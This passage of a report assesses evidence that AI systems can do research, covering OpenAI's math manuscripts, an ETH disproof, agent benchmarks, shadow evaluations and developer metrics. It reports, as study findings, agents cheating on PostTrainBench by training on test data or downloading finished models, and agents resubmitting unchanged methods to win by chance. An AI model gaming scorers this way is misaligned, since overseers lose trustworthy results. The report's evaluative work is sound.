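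The prompt quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which made false proofs more likely. First Proof, by contrast, uses negative scores, so a system with no proof scores better by submitting nothing.

A day after releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

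Experts had not read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is low. First Proof needed thirty people for two days to grade up to 50 solutions. At that rate, grading the 722 manuscripts, many of which run to over 100 pages, would take about 870 person-days, or 29 working days for the same thirty people.

At publication, 127 of the solved problems in the collection had Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results did. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. If 95% of the roughly 216 results that still lack a Lean proof are correct, about 11 are false, and readers wouldn't know which ones.

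Coverage may also be uneven across fields. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other mathematicians complained that some papers were too badly written to follow. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

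The figure of 722 therefore counts manuscripts rather than discoveries. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Anyone who cites one of these results should say whether it has a Lean proof and whether an outside expert has read it.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on $n$ variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition gives a required value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its required value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps.

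Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ time in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, a better algorithm could reduce the exponent, but not below $cn$.

OpenAI's paper presents an algorithm that does. For a formula with $m$ conditions, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as

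$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The first factor is comparatively small. In the second, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any positive $c$. The proof, if correct, therefore refutes the hypothesis.

The improvement grows extremely slowly, however. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables is $n$, which is no better than trying every choice. It falls to half of $n$ only when the formula has $2^{256}$ variables, or about $10^{77}$. The actual constant may differ, but the bound gives no reason to expect faster software soon.

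Both companies published a written proof and a Lean proof. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, so it does not verify the paper's exact bound. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* confirms that the weaker bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports criticism of OpenAI for choosing its own experts instead of letting the academic community choose them. But these three have no obvious reason to favour the company's claim. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis, but Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it, and Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard (2026), that he would much rather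 a human had disproved it.

Outside the review, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof within two days. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the result as awaiting the experts' decision. Even without the review's verdict, the two Lean proofs and two simpler versions are strong evidence that the claim is correct.

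If the ETH is false, the results that depend on it lose their support, but they may still be true. For example, researchers used it to show that some methods of finding groups of mutually connected points in a network were close to the best possible. They may still be close to the best, but proving it would require another argument. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

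On the same day, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other mathematicians can't yet check the claim.

### Laboratory findings and missing records

A laboratory result needs physical evidence, and that evidence can be misread. A 2023 paper reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned the method used to identify them. Repeating the same synthesis and analysis could repeat a misidentification, so a replication should also measure the product in a different way. A model's opinion is a poor substitute for such a measurement. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes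 from flawed ones.

Replication also can't settle who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Even if a second laboratory confirmed that the enzymes work as described, the dispute over credit would remain. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need a dated record of what the researchers knew, what they told the model, and what it then suggested.

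Many developers of research agents don't publish such records. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that others can run, most of them for computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported a method of checking whether a result was new for 38%. The novelty figure is less certain than the other two because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about it.

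Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one of them, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation built into the loop. Seven just reran their experiments mechanically, and the ninth's developers claimed validation without an external check.

Researchers who have an agent's code without the random seeds or traces can run the agent again, but they can't reconstruct the run behind a published finding or find out how many earlier runs failed.

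## Judging claims that AI can do research

A correct proof or a confirmed finding shows that an AI system can contribute to research. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume much more: that AI systems will soon carry out AI research by themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to test this, which are giving agents research tasks with an automatic scorer, submitting AI-written papers to peer review, and running shadow evaluations. Agents have beaten people on some of the automatically scored tasks. But in shadow evaluations based on two unpublished papers, the researchers who wrote the papers graded agents' answers to the same research questions and rejected those answers.

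### Improving a score that somebody else chose

Post-training turns a base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise the score of one of four small base models on one of seven benchmarks. Agents could search the web, collect data and choose any training method, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

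The agents were compared with the official post-trained versions of the same models, which averaged 51.1%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and those trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. Some of that gain may have come from teaching the models how to format an answer. When the base models were shown a few worked examples, without further training, they averaged 18.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the agent's.

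The average gives each benchmark a weight inversely proportional to the gap between the base and official models. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $o_i$ are the scores of the agent's model, the base model and the official model on benchmark $i$, and $\bar a$, $\bar b$ and $\bar o$ are the weighted averages, these weights imply that

$$\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\bar o-\bar b}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{a_i-b_i}{o_i-b_i}.$$

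An agent's overall share of the gap closed is therefore the unweighted average of its shares on the seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6 closed 36% overall. It closed 89% on function calling, where the model must call software with exactly the right arguments, but only about a tenth on creative writing and on competition mathematics. Function calling alone accounts for over a third of its overall progress.

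Agents beat the official version in three cases. Two were in function calling, where one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. In the third, an agent scored 33% and the official version 31% on about 450 science questions, a difference that could be due to chance. As Rank and colleagues point out, the official versions took far more computing but had to be good at many things, including conversation and safety, while each agent optimised for one benchmark. For a direct comparison with people, researchers would have to give engineers the same single benchmark, one chip and ten hours.

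Newer agents score much higher. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version, so it closed 79% of the gap between them. It beat the official version in function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but was far behind in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%.

The metric does not measure any abilities the model lost during training, because the scorer checks only the benchmark that the agent was optimising. It also does not cover decisions made before the run, such as which ability was worth improving and whether the benchmark measured it. Some agents cheated by training on the test set or downloading a finished model. A judge model checked for cheating, and any run it caught received the base model's score.

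The NanoGPT speedrun has an even simpler measure, the time it takes to train a small language model to a set quality. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had beaten the human baseline through a large automated search over training configurations. A claimed record is easy to check if the code is public, since anyone with the right chips can run it. But a recipe that speeds up training for a very small model may not help with a large one, and nobody can tell from the search unless larger models are added to the test.

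### When the agent has to find the method

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, left more of the work to the agent. They took five papers that leading AI conferences had highlighted in 2025, kept each paper's data, scorer and baseline methods, and removed the new method it proposed. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, three per paper (6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 32%). On average, it completed 26.5% of the 39 smaller tasks that made up the five papers.

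The agent was compared with the researchers' published results. That is a demanding standard, and reporting an agent's score as a percentage of it can make failure look like near-success. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of the researchers' 88.0% but lower than the 86.8% achieved by the baseline code the agent started with.

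Even the agent's single success was mixed. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589 on one of two measures, well above the authors' 0.463, but none of its runs reached the supplied baseline on the other measure.

To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the central idea of the missing method. It still fell short of the baselines. In one case, it described the method correctly, but its program never produced the artificial training data that the method depends on, and it scored under 2% of the original authors' score. Carrying out the idea was evidently the greater obstacle for this agent, which had 12 hours and $10 of model fees per run. Its own ideas also lacked variety, and in more than 20 runs at the task about learning categories, every method used the same approach.

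### Automated alignment researchers and 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with people on AI safety research. Two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to make small language models less prone to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks.

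For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

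The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours.

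The people, however, never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. There were only about four human ideas per behaviour. If the human and AI scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four about 1.0. The agents could also build on one another's results. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved general ability scored above zero, and one round of feedback might have made some of those ideas work.

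The agents' cost advantage is more convincing. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and each researcher cost $150 an hour. Excluding chips, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. If a company only wants the best method for its money, 150 cheap attempts are a real advantage, regardless of how good a single idea is.

For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and a selected method for each behaviour worked on larger models. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 was included in the reported results.

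In another experiment, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that once people have supplied the literature and a good score to optimise, a further idea from an expert adds little. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because all of them first read a survey of the published literature.

### AI-written papers under peer review

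Peer review tests the whole process, from the question to the finished paper. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 system produced three manuscripts for blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. With one success in three, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%, so the result is almost no guide to how often the system could do this again.

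The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research. A main conference is usually harder to get into than a workshop. How much people helped is less clear, because Kirgis and colleagues say in one place that they only prepared the manuscript, and in another that they also did internal review and replied to reviewers. That reply can affect the decision, so an acceptance that depended on it would be partly a human achievement.

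We know how many papers were submitted in Sakana AI's trial, but a developer could submit many papers and announce only the one that gets accepted. AI systems make this much cheaper, because generating another paper costs far less than paying a researcher for months of work.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal about human papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results: the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These two figures are consistent. If both committees accept a share $a$ of papers and disagree on a share $d$, half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted. The share of its accepted papers that the second would reject is then

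$$\frac{d}{2a},$$

which is one half when $a$ and $d$ are both a quarter.

A single acceptance is weak evidence, but an acceptance rate can be informative. If a developer declared every submission in advance, 50 papers would usually be enough to distinguish a system with a 10% acceptance rate from a conference average of 25%. This would add to the workload of reviewers, who already have too many papers to read. Even a high rate wouldn't show that the findings were correct, because NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line.

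### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues developed shadow evaluation to combine open-ended questions with expert graders. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave an agent one research question from each paper. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

The "Personas" question came from a paper by researchers including two at the UK AI Security Institute. The question was whether a language model's personality can be measured and controlled as a position in a space of traits by changing the numbers the model learned in training. The "TabPFN" question came from a paper whose lead author works at the University of Toronto. The task was to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data,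 and stays silent when the data change harmlessly.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 of credit for model fees, separate credit for chips, a computer with full internet access, and several AI tools that could review its drafts. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
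|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Both authors thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The Personas agent also found that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make the model behave harmfully more broadly, a small finding that interested its reviewer.

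From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement of what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
- Little creativity after a setback. When the AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
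- No return to the start. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline.
- Poor use of resources. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.
- Instructions that faded over time. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

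The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. This could mean that models judge research better than they conduct it, although both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. If models do judge research better, developers might use their reviews to train better research agents.

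To check whether the scaffold or the model had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset with the right kind of change, while the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, though in the opposite way from the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

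Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the main runs. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, but individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop, but none did. Seven expected selective reporting. The team's review of the logs found no significant reward hacking, though the Personas grader thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Recording predictions in advance stops a team from claiming afterwards that everyone expected the outcome.

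### How much two rejections show

If agents had a 30% chance of success on each paper, both papers would fail 49% of the time, so two rejections are quite compatible with the survey's median estimate. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from zero to 84%. The low scores and detailed logs contain a lot of information that the interval leaves out. Neither paper came close to succeeding, and the same failures appeared with a second model. But two questions can't represent AI research as a whole.

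The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment he would have left out of a formal review, the Personas grader said the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. A blind reviewer could not have made that criticism. But the grader's main objections, such as that the traits seemed hand-picked and that a measure might be circular, would count against any paper, and the AI reviewers had raised them too.

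Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They patched a bug that crashed sessions, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The extension and the rewrite helped the agents. The bug probably hurt them, because each of the 19 resets erased some of what the agent was keeping track of. But the run with 14 resets and the run with five failed in similar ways. The task may also have encouraged weak papers by requiring the agent to produce one even if it had nothing worth publishing.

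The lack of a human baseline is a more serious gap. No outside researcher attempted either question with the same six days and budget, and the original teams had taken months. People's work often fails review too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human code, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. If a competent outsider also earned a 2 out of 6 after six days, an agent's 2 would not show that it did worse than a person given the same time. Adding such attempts, and not telling graders who wrote each paper, would improve the method considerably.

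Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team discloses this and has released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the detailed logs. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Conclusions about Opus 4.8 go out of date quickly, and the team planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models.

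### What the developers measure

AI companies can see how much their own researchers use AI, but outsiders can't. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, so the definition leaves out the choices that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

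OpenAI's figures, reported by Help Net Security in September, also show that its agents needed human intervention on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of them unaided. Outsiders would need the tasks and the records of each intervention to check this.

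Companies can also leave out an account of AI's contribution where readers would expect one. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, the company's main technical document on the release, doesn't mention this contribution.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. A model's ratings may be based on too loose a definition of leading, or the standard may change when the company updates the model. Anthropic could let outside researchers rate a random sample of the same work and publish how closely their ratings match the model's.

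The company also reports that its models' speed-up of training code rose from threefold to 52-fold, but that it has found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. These findings are compatible. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{1-f+f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.26$ and $s = 52$, the work as a whole goes only 1.34 times as fast. Even if that 26% took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.35. To double the overall pace, AI would have to save half of the total time. This is only an illustration, because the share of work that Claude leads may differ from its share of researchers' time, and AI also helps with work that people lead.

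### Could measurable tasks be enough?

The case for large acceleration starts with the scores that already measure much of AI development, such as how fast a model trains, how many questions it answers correctly and how often it misbehaves. An agent that improves these scores is valuable to companies even if it could never write a good paper. People can keep choosing the goals while agents do the rest, and if the rest is 90% of the work, the formula above allows up to a tenfold speed-up.

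Automatic scorers also make it easier to train better agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to generate large numbers of post-training tasks. Developers can use the records from these tasks to train a model to do post-training. The paper also lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent's work more structure. Open-ended questions with reliable grades are harder to generate.

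Running many experiments may even make up for weaker judgement. An agent that can run 150 experiments has less need to choose them well than a researcher who can run only three. This argument explains why the automated alignment researchers did so well and why human suggestions didn't help them. It has also begun to apply to realistic work. In an early study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Both scores come from the kind of audit that the agents were optimising for, and cover only ten kinds of behaviour.

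Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, so agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still speed up the field.

### Where judgement could set the limit

The opposing argument is that a score is useful only if somebody has noticed a problem, found a measure for it and can recognise when a higher score no longer means a better model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some important tasks in alignment research are both vague and hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

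An agent can also make many attempts only if each one gives results quickly. In 48 hours, it has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day run. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow progress on harder failures, some of which may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. When each attempt takes longer, choosing the right one matters more.

This view explains the shadow evaluations better. Those agents had money and time left, so more of either would probably not have helped. The view also fits METR's failure to get a useful AI evaluation design from newer models. ResearchGym supports it only in part, because its agents kept proposing the same ideas but also failed when they were given a good one. When Kirgis and colleagues used a later model with a much larger budget, engineering was no longer the problem, which suggests that judgement became the limit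 as practical skill improved.

Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experiment design are harder to reconcile with this view. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts in those tests with less than half the computing time. Current models can evidently exercise some research judgement, at least when they are given the question and the answer is scored. Those who argue for a large acceleration have to explain why Anthropic has seen no sustained doubling when agents do so well on measurable tasks. They can reply that 26% is still too small a share to produce one.

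The disagreement therefore depends largely on how researchers at AI companies spend their time, and on whether the work that agents take over was what slowed them down. A company could test this by giving agents to some randomly chosen projects and not to others, then having outsiders judge what each project achieved after several months. Counting finished experiments would not be enough, since agents can run hundreds of them without answering a project's research question.
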